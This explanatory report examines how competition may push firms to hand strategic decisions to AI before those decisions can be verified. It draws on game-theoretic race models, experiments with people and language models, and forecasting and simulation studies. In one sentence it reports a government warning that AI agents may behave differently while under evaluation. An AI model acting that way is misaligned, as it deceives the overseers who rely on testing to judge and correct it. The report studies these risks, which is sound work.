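# Competitive pressure to hand strategic decisions to AI before they can be checked

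## What does it mean to delegate a decision to AI, and why do it in a cautious order?

For decades, organisations have let software make some narrow, repetitive decisions, such as whether to accept a card payment or what price to show for an airline seat. Large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text, have widened the range of decisions that software could plausibly make. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it send messages, change records or spend money. Companies, armed forces, governments and AI developers now have to choose which decisions to hand over to AI, and in what order. They compete with one another, and one that hands over more decisions sooner may gain an advantage that its rivals feel they have to match.

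Delegating a decision to AI means giving an AI system authority to make a decision that takes effect without a person choosing it. In advisory use, the AI forecasts, proposes or ranks options, and a person decides. The distinction does not depend on how capable the system is or how much of the work it does. A model that reads ten thousand contracts overnight and recommends one has an advisory role, while a simple one that orders printer paper when supplies run low has delegated authority. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI agents, treats delegation as an operational decision that affects quality and risk, rather than as the use of a tool.

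*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a Google DeepMind paper (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability as well as authority. Giving an AI authority may take only a password and a spending limit, but accountability is harder to transfer because nobody can sue or dismiss a program.

Real systems often mix advice and delegation. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from a Singapore government agency, distinguishes four arrangements:

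- a person approves every action;
- a person and an agent work together, with approval at significant steps;
- the agent works alone and asks only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount;
- the agent works alone and people at most audit it afterwards.

An AI purchasing agent with a payment threshold has delegated authority to make payments below the threshold, but only advises on those above it. If human approval becomes a formality, the AI's recommendation settles the outcome, which is de facto delegation.

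### Three decisions

Consider a shop reordering stock, a company deciding whether to buy a rival, and a government answering a suspected military attack.

The shop's owner finds out within days or weeks whether an order was the right size. Too large an order leaves boxes in the back room, too small a one leaves an empty shelf, and the next order can correct either. The feedback is imperfect, since an empty shelf doesn't show how many more people would have bought. But the shop makes the same decision hundreds of times a year, each mistake costs little, and the owner can cap the spending on any single order.

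A company that buys another business waits years to learn whether the purchase was a good decision. Its share price moves on the day it announces the deal, but that only reflects what investors think of it. By the time profits or losses appear, the economy and the managers have changed, and nobody can observe how the company would have done without the purchase. The company can resell the business, but probably for less and without the staff and customers who left in the meantime. Few firms make enough acquisitions to learn much about the judgment of whoever decided on them.

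If a radar warning of incoming missiles is false, everyone may know within the hour, when nothing lands. But by then the country may already have launched missiles in response, and nobody can take back that strike or the enemy's reply to it. Historians would still disagree about whether a smaller response would have ended better.

The company purchase and the military response are both unverifiable decisions. Nobody can tell how good they are when they are made, or find out soon enough and clearly enough afterwards to correct the decision-maker.

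Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, turn part of this into a formula. They call the wait for the truth about an outcome feedback latency: milliseconds for a programming error that a compiler catches, years for a venture capital investment. In their model,

cost to verify = *w* × *t* / *S*

where *w* is the price of an expert checker's time, *t* is the feedback latency and *S* is the checker's stock of experience. Keep the expert the same, stretch the wait from one week to five years, and the cost rises about 260-fold. The proportionality is an assumption and not a measurement. The reasoning behind it is that somebody carries the liability for an error for as long as it goes undetected.

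The formula gives an odd answer for the false missile warning. Checking looks easy because the truth arrives quickly, but the formula has no term for whether anyone can undo the result. Any sensible ranking of decisions needs to account for verifiability, reversibility and criticality (how bad the consequences of failure would be), which Tomašev and colleagues list as separate properties of a task.

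### The cautious order

Delegating in a cautious order means starting with low-stakes decisions that can be checked and reversed, and leaving high-stakes decisions that can't be until last. Stock orders would come first, buying a company much later, and responding to an attack last, if ever. Early delegation means handing over a decision before this order allows it.

Official advice is similar. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by the Australian Cyber Security Centre with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, recommends starting with clearly defined low-risk tasks, widening access and autonomy in phases, and rolling both back after failures. It says a person should approve high-impact actions beforehand, and the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. The agencies were more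 concerned with security breaches than with bad strategy, but the same reasoning applies to strategic decisions. They also ask organisations to put resilience, reversibility and risk containment ahead of efficiency gains, which is easier when no rival is close to overtaking them.

The reason for a cautious order is mostly to learn while mistakes do little damage. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024) supports a similar approach for a whole economy. In its economic model, if society learns about a technology's dangers over time, the best path of adoption is gradual, and typically slow at first and faster later. If the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, quicker technical progress makes the best path slower, but a race would push toward faster adoption.

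The weak point of the learning argument is its assumption that good performance on checkable decisions predicts good performance on uncheckable ones. The computer scientist Jessica Hullman doubts this for language models. In *Can AI Do Strategy? A Dialogue and Debate* (Chatterji, Csaszar and colleagues, 2026), a published debate among strategy scholars, she notes that knowledge does not necessarily transfer between related tasks in these models the way people expect it to in humans. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners also warn that agents may behave differently while under evaluation. Five years of excellent stock orders would therefore teach a firm a good deal about its own controls and how its agent fails, but rather little about whether to let the agent buy a company.

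### Four tiers, from analyst to chief executive

*Can AI Do Strategy?* (Csaszar, Lee, Zemsky and Zenger, 2026), the opening essay of the journal issue that carried the debate, compares an AI system's growing discretion to a human strategist's career.

| Tier | Human counterpart | What the AI does | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Informational support | Analyst | Scans, summarises and organises information | People, who keep all decision rights |
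| 2. Tactical recommender | Associate | Generates options and scenarios inside a frame that people set | People, who still decide |
| 3. Bounded operator | Unit manager | Makes recurring decisions within explicit limits, such as price changes | People named under formal audit and escalation rules |
| 4. Strategic executive | Chief executive | Proposes or carries out major commitments, such as mergers | Unsettled until the firm has clear rules on authority and liability |

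Tiers 1 and 2 are advisory use, and tier 3 is delegation. Tier 4 includes both, since it covers systems that propose a merger and systems that carry one out. This difference matters to a firm worried about its rivals, because it might get much of the value from the proposal alone.

How far up a system moves depends, on this account, on four conditions:

- Verifiability: can anyone score the decisions credibly and repeatedly? The shop can. The company has a handful of cases at best, and the government has, with luck, none, which leaves it with simulations.
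- A bounded downside, through budgets, guardrails or the ability to reverse course. A spending cap does the job for stock. It does much less for a purchase that could sink the buyer, and nothing for a war.
- A specifiable objective. Here the trouble is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Even the shop can get this wrong: an agent with the sole goal of avoiding empty shelves will overbuy. "A good acquisition" is harder to pin down, and a government under attack wants to survive, to deter and to avoid starting a war by mistake, all at once.
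- Accountability: can the organisation assign responsibility and audit what the system did?

Csaszar and colleagues rank the difficulty of the reasoning separately from the tiers of delegation. Their scale has four levels of causal reasoning, from forecasting trends at the bottom to inventing a new business model at the top. Adjusting inventory is on level 1. Evaluating an acquisition is only on level 2, because many firms have bought other firms and left data behind. Yet making the acquisition is in tier 4 of delegation. An AI could be competent at the reasoning and still lack a record that would persuade a board to let it sign the deal.

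Acquisitions can be scored quickly by the stock market's first reaction, but that reaction is only an opinion about the deal. The essay describes a study in the same issue, by Kumar and colleagues, in which machine learning models trained on past deals could outperform human decision makers on this score. The result is real evidence of some skill, but a board that accepted the score as its measure of success would only make an unverifiable decision look verifiable.

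### Whether the market keeps the order unaided

Csaszar and colleagues predict from the four conditions that AI will enter strategy first where people can measure its performance, regardless of how shallow or deep the reasoning is. Owners give up control once they have seen a track record. The researchers compare this to automated trading, where competition quickly moved decisions to machines after a trusted metric showed that the machines did better. If the prediction holds generally, the market will produce a roughly cautious order without a regulator, because nobody can show that a machine is better at decisions nobody can score. The order would be only roughly cautious because a decision can be easy to score but impossible to undo.

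So far, people have mostly used AI agents in ways that fit this cautious order. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 actions by agents running on the company's Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. Nearly half were in software engineering, where tests can quickly show whether code works. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the actions, and only 0.8% appeared irreversible. Hardly any of the actions resembled a strategic decision such as buying a company. The figures should also be discounted somewhat because Claude classified the actions, the data come from one provider, and counting single actions inflates the share of coding, which takes many small steps.

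People were also less involved in harder tasks, which runs against the cautious order. They were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic offers two explanations: approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and experienced users, who may bring the harder tasks, let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. Data from its coding product support the second. As users gained experience, the share of sessions in which they approved everything automatically rose from about 20% to over 40%, and the share of turns they interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. This may be a better style of supervision rather than a weaker one, but it depends on the programmer being able to see when something has gone wrong.

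One worry about a cautious order is that the largest gains lie in the decisions nobody can check. Csaszar and colleagues judge that choosing among new strategic models, or building one, is arguably worth orders of magnitude more than optimising within a familiar one, and that the results may take years to appear or never appear. They want tools that help people do this work rather than take it over. But a firm that believes their estimate, and suspects its rival does too, has a reason to skip ahead and delegate these decisions to AI.

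In his contribution to the debate, Felipe Csaszar would use AI where outcomes are verifiable and feedback loops are short, and keep human oversight where stakes are high and feedback is weak. He also expects the firms that move fastest to build their decision processes around AI to gain an advantage. A board with an aggressive competitor may find it can't keep that oversight and also move fast enough to compete.

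Catalini and colleagues start from the same pattern of early adoption but forecast the reverse. The first popular AI products produced output that people could check in seconds, such as chat, images and short pieces of code. In their model, automating a task pays once the machine costs less than the human wage, and verifying it is affordable only if checking stays within a budget. A firm can automate a task even when it cannot afford to verify the result. More computing power keeps lowering the cost of automation, while human time and experience limit verification, so a growing set of tasks becomes cheap to automate but too expensive to check. High-level strategy is expensive to automate at first, so prices keep firms to the cautious order only until that cost falls. This is theory, without data on firms that have handed strategic decisions to agents they could not check. *HAIF* similarly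 assumes that single organisations will ratchet delegation upward under productivity pressure.

Usage figures like Anthropic's can't be used to choose between the two forecasts, because both predict the cautious pattern seen so far. The forecasts differ on what a board will do when a rival gives an AI system authority over a decision that nobody can score. The first predicts that the board will wait because it has no track record to justify doing the same, while the second predicts that it will follow because it sees the harm in waiting more clearly than the risk. The rival may also have gained nothing worth matching. The strategy scholar Teppo Felin argues in the debate that AI cannot do strategy at all because it recombines patterns from the past, but even if he is right, the board may not be able to tell for years.

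## When does competition push rivals to delegate early?

A rival's decision to delegate puts pressure on a firm to do the same only if falling behind would hurt the firm more than its own AI's mistakes would. A small game with invented numbers illustrates this. Economists have studied more complex versions of the game as models of the race to build advanced AI.

### Two firms and one decision

Two firms can each delegate the same decision or wait. If both wait, each earns 10. If only one delegates, it gains 3 by getting ahead, and the other loses 5 by falling behind. If both delegate, neither gets ahead, so neither the gain nor the loss applies.

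Delegating early also carries a risk. Each delegator bears an expected loss *L*, which is the probability that its AI decides badly multiplied by what that would cost the delegator. It also imposes an expected loss *E* on its rival, for instance because a reckless price cut drags down the whole market. One firm's earnings then look like this:

| | Rival waits | Rival delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm waits | 10 | 5 − *E* |
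| Firm delegates | 13 − *L* | 10 − *L* − *E* |

If the rival waits, delegating beats waiting when 13 − *L* is more than 10, so when *L* is below 3. If the rival delegates, the firm compares 10 − *L* − *E* with 5 − *E*. The *E* is the same on both sides and drops out, so delegating pays when *L* is below 5. That gives three cases, shown here with *E* set at 4:

| | Rival waits: delegate or wait | Rival delegates: delegate or wait | Outcome |
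|---|---|---|---|
| *L* = 2 | 11 or 10 | 4 or 1 | Both delegate and earn 4 |
| *L* = 4 | 9 or 10 | 2 or 1 | Both wait and earn 10, or both delegate and earn 2 |
| *L* = 6 | 7 or 10 | 0 or 1 | Both wait and earn 10 |

When *L* is below 3, each firm does better by delegating no matter what its rival does, yet both end up with less than if neither could delegate. Between 3 and 5, the firms are in an assurance game, where each prefers to hold back if the other does and to delegate otherwise. Above 5, each firm does better by holding back even if its rival delegates.

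None of these thresholds depends on *E*. A firm doesn't bear the loss it causes its rival, and it suffers the loss its rival causes whether or not it delegates too. Raising *E* from 4 to 40 would make joint delegation disastrous for both firms without giving either any more reason to wait. Only something that turns part of *E* into *L*, such as a successful lawsuit, would change the choice.

The middle case exists because a firm loses more by falling behind than it gains by getting ahead. If the 3 and the 5 were swapped, a firm with *L* at 4 would delegate only if its rival waited, so only one of the two would delegate.

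In the assurance game, a firm's choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. Delegating is the better choice if the firm believes the probability that its rival will delegate is above (*L* − 3)/2. This threshold is 50% when *L* is 4 and 10% when *L* is 3.2.

The firms also have to estimate *L*, and they have little evidence for doing so when a decision can't be verified. Suppose one firm estimates it at 2 and the other at 4. The first delegates, as it would whatever its rival did, and the second follows, still believing that both should have waited.

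So far, delegation has only shifted profit between the firms and added risk. Suppose every delegator also gains *v*, because the AI decides faster or more cheaply. A lone delegator now earns 13 + *v* − *L*, and two delegators earn 10 + *v* − *L* − *E* each. The thresholds for *L* rise to 3 + *v* and 5 + *v*, and still don't depend on *E*. But both firms now do better by delegating together than by waiting together if *v* is greater than *L* + *E*, which is 6 when *L* is 2 and *E* is 4. If *v* is below 6, they still delegate and end up worse off than if both had waited. An observer who sees only that two competitors have delegated the same decision can't tell whether it left them better or worse off. A *v* above 6 makes delegation better for the two firms, but this calculation leaves out any harm to customers or the public.

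Real firms can also respond to each other. Set *v* back to zero, let the firms earn these amounts year after year, and suppose one of them delegates in secret. Its rival eventually finds out and delegates too, for good. Let *d* be the share of the future that passes before the rival responds, counting near years more heavily than distant ones. Delegating first then pays only if

3*d* > *L* + (1 − *d*)*E*

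With *L* at 1 and *E* at 4, the secret has to last for 71% of that future, although the same firm would always delegate in the one-off game. If the rival would notice at once, going first is never worthwhile. *E* affects the firm's decision again, but only as the harm it expects to receive when its rival copies it, because the harm it causes still doesn't reduce its own payoff.

### Models of the race to build AI

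The best-known early model of an AI race is *Racing to the Precipice*, published in 2016 by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) restate it in full in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. Several teams race to build an AI powerful enough to transform society. Each team has a randomly drawn capability and chooses once how much safety to keep, from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's level of safety is also the probability of avoiding a disaster that would leave every team with nothing. Teams differ from pure profit-seekers only in their enmity, which is how bad a team finds a rival's victory, from 0 (no loss at all) to 1 (as bad as the disaster).

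When the teams know one another's capabilities, the result is simple:

winner's safety = lead over the runner-up / enmity

with a maximum of 1. The runner-up could always win by cutting its own safety far enough, so the leader keeps only as much safety as it can without making that worthwhile. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, the winner's safety is 0.25, which means a 75% chance of disaster. More teams make it worse because the expected lead shrinks. If the highest possible capability is 0.5 and enmity is 1, the formula gives a disaster risk of 83% with two teams and 92% with five. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams who know more about their position in the race can create a higher overall risk.

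Each team in this model chooses only once, so no team can see a rival being careful and respond in kind. In 2026 the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh published two models in which firms do watch each other. One of the papers, *Racing to Ruin*, starts from remarks at the World Economic Forum that January. Asked whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so". Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed, but thought an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. These preferences match an assurance game, in which each player prefers to hold back if the others do too.

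*Racing to Ruin* models two firms that advance their technology at the same fixed speed until they stop, and a firm that stops can't start again. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm is still advancing, and it permanently ends both firms' profits.

If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race has an upper limit in equilibrium, meaning when neither firm could gain by changing its strategy alone. The limit is the point where the risk of losing everything rises to match the proportional gain in profit from going further, for a firm that assumes its rival will stay where it is. No equilibrium goes past this point, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will see it stop and have no reason to continue. The race also goes at least as far as a firm would go if its rival had never left the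 start.

Delay can remove the ceiling. For one family of profit functions, Fudenberg and Koh calculate exactly how much delay it takes. Let *α* be the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profit, *β* the rate at which its rival's progress lowers it, *r* the discount rate and *λ* the rate at which disasters arrive during the race. Racing for ever is an equilibrium if news of a stop takes longer, on average, than

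(*λ* − *α* + *β*) / (*r* × *α*)

With the illustrative values (*λ* = 1, *α* = 0.5, *β* = 0.25, *r* = 0.1), the limit is 15 units of time. If the unit is a year, these values assume a 63% chance of disaster in each year of racing, so the limit is less forgiving than it looks. Lowering *λ* to 0.6, which still means a 45% chance each year, cuts the limit to 7 years. If news arrives faster than the limit, both firms stop in every equilibrium, but they overshoot the ceiling for a while because each would like the other to stop first.

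Distrust does more damage. Suppose each firm suspects that its rival will never stop, even when stopping would be in the rival's interest. With low trust, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster. With medium trust, racing for ever and stopping together are both equilibria. With high trust, two rational firms might still race for ever, but the probability of this has an upper limit that falls rapidly as trust grows.

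Faster news can even prevent cooperation, because each firm is then tempted to keep going until it has proof that the other has stopped. With the values above and a rival that is about 8% likely to be rational, the equilibrium in which the firms stop together disappears once the average delay falls below about 2.3 units of time. Cooperation returns only when the delay falls below about 0.6.

In the second model, from *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), stopping is no longer permanent, and firms can slow down, pause and speed up whenever they like. Safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, between 0 (a standstill) and 1 (the firms' top speed). Disaster becomes possible when the leading firm's technology gets ahead of safety, and the danger lasts until safety catches up, even if both firms pause. Racing means going at full speed, and pacing means keeping level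 with safety.

Which of these the firms end up doing depends on how dangerous racing is. The model sums this up in a single number, the constant rate of disaster that would make racing exactly as valuable as it is. If the firms start level with each other and with safety, then:

- below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not;
- between that value and (1 − *g*)*α*, racing and pacing are both equilibria;
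- above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is an equilibrium and racing for ever is not.

When *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *g* is 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Faster safety research, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing.

In the lowest range, both firms earn more by racing, even counting the risk, so the race isn't a trap for them. The same is true in the small game when *v* exceeds *L* + *E*, where both firms gain from delegating. But the model counts only the firms' profits, so society may still lose badly. The middle range is an assurance game, in which a firm that slows down alone earns less. In one example with a danger of 0.9, a leader that slows until its rival catches up and then races again earns 0.3396 for each unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races without a break. That difference of only 1.5% is enough to keep the race going.

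In this model, the firms can sustain restraint whenever both prefer it, unlike in the small game with *L* below 3, because a rival sees any acceleration and can match it immediately. This is no longer true when Fudenberg and Koh hide each firm's newest systems until release. A firm can then race in secret, and by the time its rival notices, the lead is too large to close. In the middle range, pacing now survives only if the lag before a rival sees new systems is short enough. Using the same values, a discount rate of 3 and a constant danger, the longest tolerable lag works out at about 0.2 units of time when the danger is 0.7 and about 0.6 when it is 0.9. Restraint can therefore withstand more secrecy when the race is more dangerous, provided that the firms agree on how dangerous it is.

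### How people and language models play

All of this assumes that firms calculate correctly. Another group of models assumes only that players tend to copy whoever is earning more. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) summarises the basic version, in which unsafe developers move *s* times as fast as safe ones but lose everything with probability *p*. When the prize for finishing first outweighs everything else, unsafe development is better for the group only if *p* is below 1 − 1/*s*, but it spreads as long as *p* is below 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe developers are 1.5 times as fast, unsafe development therefore spreads at any risk between 33% and 78%, even though the group would be better off developing safely. Cimpeanu and colleagues found that unsafe development becomes much less common when a few players have far more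 connections than the rest, as happens in real industries.

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested a game of this kind on people recruited online and paired as rival companies. In each round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half. Unsafe also paid more: against a rival who chose Safe, it earned 2.4 units and Safe earned 1, and against a rival who chose Unsafe, it earned 2 and Safe earned 0.6. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, or each player won 50 if they tied.

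At the end of the race, a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose all earnings from it. The probability of a setback was the player's share of unsafe rounds multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

At the 90% maximum, two players who chose Unsafe in every round of a nine-round race could expect about 7 units each, while two who always chose Safe would get 59. Participants still chose Unsafe 56% of the time, the same as at the 60% maximum. At the 10% maximum, where both players do slightly better if both choose Unsafe (about 61 units each), the rate was 64%. These rates come from 2,888 decisions by 338 participants, excluding the first round.

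The results supported neither of the predictions registered in advance. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no detectable difference, and participants' appetite for risk, measured with a separate gamble, didn't predict how they played. The finding in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised their odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third.

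This is weak evidence for the strong claim in the paper's title. The estimate is barely significant by the usual standard (p = 0.048), and is not significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen Unsafe themselves, those ahead were, if anything, more likely than those behind to choose it again. The rules also make Unsafe less risky for a player who is losing, because losers never suffer a setback. A firm that has fallen behind can still be harmed by its own AI's bad decisions.

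The evidence that players copied each other is better. In the simpler regressions, a player's odds of choosing Unsafe more than doubled if the opponent had chosen it in the previous round. But the effect falls just short of significance (p = 0.057) in the preregistered type of analysis, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. And since every participant had a rival, we can't tell from the experiment how people would have played without one.

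Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play both sides of the same two-player game. They collected 60 sequences of play from each of seven models and compared the first five rounds with those of 340 people. People chose Unsafe 56% of the time. GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22%, Claude Opus 5 33%, GPT-5.4-nano 54%, and three Gemini models between 73% and 83%. Individual people varied widely, while most of the models each kept to a narrow range of behaviour.

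Falling behind had no consistent effect on how often the models chose Unsafe. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. But when its prompt described the company's executive as a risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Pham and colleagues think this is probably because unsafe play puts a player in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano, given no such description, chose Unsafe about 85% of the time regardless of its position. The description mattered far more than the position. Changing it from the most cautious to the most risk-seeking raised unsafe play by between 50 and 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

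It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers checked comprehension in detail on a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. The study's results are weak evidence of how a firm's most capable AI would handle a real rivalry. They suggest, however, that if a firm let an AI decide how hard to compete, the AI's behaviour could vary greatly depending on which model the firm bought and how it worded the instructions.

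### Where delegation differs from a race

A company has one position in a technology race, but it makes many kinds of decision, each with its own *L*, *E* and *v*. For reordering stock, *v* probably exceeds *L* + *E*, so competition only speeds up something worth doing, but *v* may not exceed *L* + *E* for buying another company. Competition could therefore break the cautious order for some decisions and leave it intact for others. Rivals also have a milder response than the race models allow, because they can delegate only the kind of decision that a competitor has delegated and remain cautious about the rest.

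The disaster is different too. In both of Fudenberg and Koh's models, it ruins both firms, and only the leader's technology affects how likely it is. That shared ruin gives a selfish firm its reason to hold back. By contrast, a bad acquisition mostly ruins the buyer, and a reckless pricing agent may hurt its competitors more than its owner. When most of the harm falls on others, *L* is small and the pressure to delegate is strongest.

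Each extra delegator also adds risk, so a firm that holds back reduces the danger to a rival that delegates. Fudenberg and Koh suspect that if the second firm's technology contributed to the danger, its withdrawal could embolden the firm still racing. They also consider a danger that persists after both firms stop, which resembles an AI that keeps its authority. A high but steady risk then no longer restrains either firm, because stopping protects little when they may lose everything anyway.

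In both models, technology is permanent once built, but a firm can sometimes take authority back from an AI. Easy reversal lowers *L*, which makes early delegation more tempting, but it also lets two firms return to waiting after they have both gone too far. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh expect that if stopping were reversible, the threat to resume could either hold firms to an early stop or keep a race going beyond the ceiling. Reversal may help little with unverifiable decisions, because a firm withdraws authority when it sees that something has gone wrong, and it may see nothing for years.

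The largest difference is probably what rivals can see. Anyone can test an AI model once it's on sale, but outsiders can hardly tell whether a person or a program picked an acquisition target. With de facto delegation, even the person who signed may not be sure. In the two-firm game, *d* is 1 if the rival never discovers the delegation. The threat of a response then disappears, and a firm gains by delegating first whenever *L* is below 3. Audits or disclosure rules might shorten the delay, if anyone can design ones that detect delegation.

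Firms may also react to delegation that never happened. In the race models, news about a rival arrives late but is always true. In practice, news about delegation comes from press releases and rumours, and a company that claims to have an AI-run strategy department may only be using AI for advice. With *L* at 3.2, a rival that thinks the claim has more than a 10% chance of being true will delegate in response. The first company then has a reason to delegate too, because its rival has actually done so.

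Finally, the race models assume that moving faster brings more profit, but nobody has shown that handing over a strategic decision brings more profit. If a firm can get most of the benefit from AI advice while a person still decides, the gain of 3 and the loss of 5 both shrink towards zero, and even a small *L* makes waiting the better choice.

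## How well do AI systems make strategic decisions?

The loss *L* in the two-firm game depends on how often the AI makes bad decisions, so a firm considering early delegation needs to estimate that rate. Researchers have recently tested AI on forecasting which ventures will succeed, running a simulated company, and predicting how investors react to acquisitions. The results conflict, and the most impressive result covers only a small part of strategy.

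### Predicting which option will do better

The best evidence in AI's favour comes from a forecasting contest. Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, asked people and language models to predict which of 30 technology projects would raise the most money on Kickstarter, a website where the public pays in advance for products that don't exist yet. The researchers collected all the predictions over three days in the autumn of 2025, while fundraising was still open, and put them in a public archive before the results came in. The models therefore couldn't have read about the results in training, as they may have in the many tests of AI forecasting that use past events.

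Each model read two 500-word summaries at a time, wrote an analysis and picked the project it expected to raise more money. It compared every pair of projects twice, once in each order, for a total of 870 comparisons, and the projects were ranked by number of wins. A group of 346 managers recruited online divided the same comparisons among themselves, judging three each. Three investors with MBA training ranked all 30 projects on paper while being filmed, without digital help.

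The main score is a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for one no better than chance.

| | Rank correlation with money raised | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.74 | 79% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.71 | 78% |
| Best investor | 0.45 | 67% |
| Managers combined | 0.19 | 56% |
| Worst investor | 0.04 | 52% |

Thirty projects is a small sample. Gemini's lead over the managers is statistically significant (p = 0.001), but its lead over the best investor falls just short of significance at the usual 0.05 level (p = 0.063). Gemini was also the best of about twenty models, and picking the top model after seeing the results tends to overstate its ability. In a second round with 26 other projects and no human forecasters, the models scored slightly lower and their ranking was only partly the same. The two Claude models, though also leading models, came near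 the bottom of the AI ranking.

The gap looks different when measured by money raised. The projects raised between $10 and $481,926, and the top five took about 88% of the total, so identifying those five matters far more than ranking the rest. The five projects the managers collectively ranked highest raised 85% as much as the true top five. That is as good as many of the better models and well above the best investor's 50%. As a group, the managers could barely rank the full set of projects but were still good at finding the ones that raised the most. This result fits poorly with the claim in the paper's abstract that the differences persist across several measures.

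Csaszar and colleagues also report that human-AI teams did not beat the best model alone, but these "teams" were finished rankings that the researchers merged. Combining Gemini's ranking with the best investor's gave 0.67, below Gemini's own 0.74. This is a good reason not to average a strong forecaster's ranking with a weaker one's. The study didn't test what would happen if an investor read Gemini's analysis and argued with it, and the researchers acknowledge that people and AI might do better by working together during the forecast.

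Acquisitions are much closer to what a board has to decide than Kickstarter campaigns are, since those end within weeks and thousands of strangers decide the outcome. But the evidence on acquisitions is weaker. In *The Role of Predictions in Acquisition Decision Making*, Qu, Kumar and Tong (2026) used a random forest, a program that averages the output of hundreds of decision trees, rather than a language model. They trained it on 10,590 acquisitions by American companies between 1976 and 2012, then used it to predict how the buyer's share price would react to 2,647 later deals.

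The paper that set out the four tiers of delegation described this as a case of machine learning that could outperform human decision makers, but the margin is thin. The model correctly predicted the direction of the reaction in 1,530 deals, or 57.8%. Qu and colleagues compare this with 50% for a coin toss and with 51.8%, the share of the earlier deals that investors had welcomed. But investors welcomed 1,525 of the later deals, so always guessing "up" would have been right just five fewer times than the model. When the model predicted a fall, the price fell 344 times and rose 339 times, so a board that followed its predictions would have turned down almost as many well-received deals as badly received ones.

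The model's forecasts still showed some skill. The share price fell after 50% of the deals with a negative forecast and 40% of those with a positive one, and the model explained about 4% of the variation in investors' reactions. Qu and colleagues correctly point out that fund managers can profit from forecasts this weak, but fund managers spread their risk over many bets, and a company buying its main rival can't. Every deal in the data was also one that managers had chosen and completed, so nobody knows how the model would have judged the ones they dropped. At best, the study supports advisory use, in which a model screens deals that people have already picked.

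### Running a company for several years

Strategy usually involves a series of decisions, each limiting the next. In *How Well Can AI Do Strategy?*, Allen and McDonald (2026) tested 34 language models on such decisions using Back Bay Battery, a business school teaching simulation. The player runs a battery maker for eight simulated years. An established type of battery brings in about 80% of revenue at the start, but its sales drop around year four. Sales of a newer type can grow very fast, but only after several years of research spending that reduces profit. Each year the player sets 14 numbers, covering prices, sales forecasts and research budgets. The simulation ends early if the player misses forecasts too badly or loses money three years in a row.

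Models might have read published advice on how to win the simulation, so Allen and McDonald renamed the company, its products and its customers. The disguise seems to have worked. In a check on six models, four could explain the original simulation when asked about it by name, but none gave useful advice on the disguised version.

The final score gives equal weight to total profit, total revenue and last-year revenue from the new battery. Allen and McDonald compared the models' scores with those of 249 MBA students on their first attempts. Models from 2022 and 2023 did much worse than the students. By early 2025 several did better than the student average. OpenAI's o3-mini scored highest, followed by o4-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. But GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored below the students when Allen and McDonald ran them in August 2025, and so did Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini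 3 in December.

The newer models mostly went wrong by favouring the legacy business. They made good profits from the old battery but invested too little in the new one to benefit from its growth. Gemini 2.5 Pro's stated reason for one such choice was "preserving our limited capital for the core business". The newer models also tended to get fired earlier, but they favoured the legacy business even in an easier mode where nobody can be fired.

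Release date may not explain why newer models did worse. The version names of o3 and o4-mini carry the same date, 16 April 2025, but the two models fell on opposite sides of the student average. The lighter models also did better than the heavier ones. Allen and McDonald suggest that developers have tuned their top models for coding, chat and science at the expense of strategic judgment. That's plausible, but they didn't test it.

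The results also depend on how performance is measured. Nobody told the models what to maximise, and two of the three measures reward growth. GPT-5 and o3 did well on profit alone, and an owner who wanted to take cash out of a declining product might prefer their plan. When Allen and McDonald added an instruction to focus on the emerging technology, GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved only slightly. With the same instruction, o3-mini overspent on the new battery and was fired early. A firm that delegated this job would have to choose both the right model and the right wording, and it would discover a mistake only after several years of lost sales.

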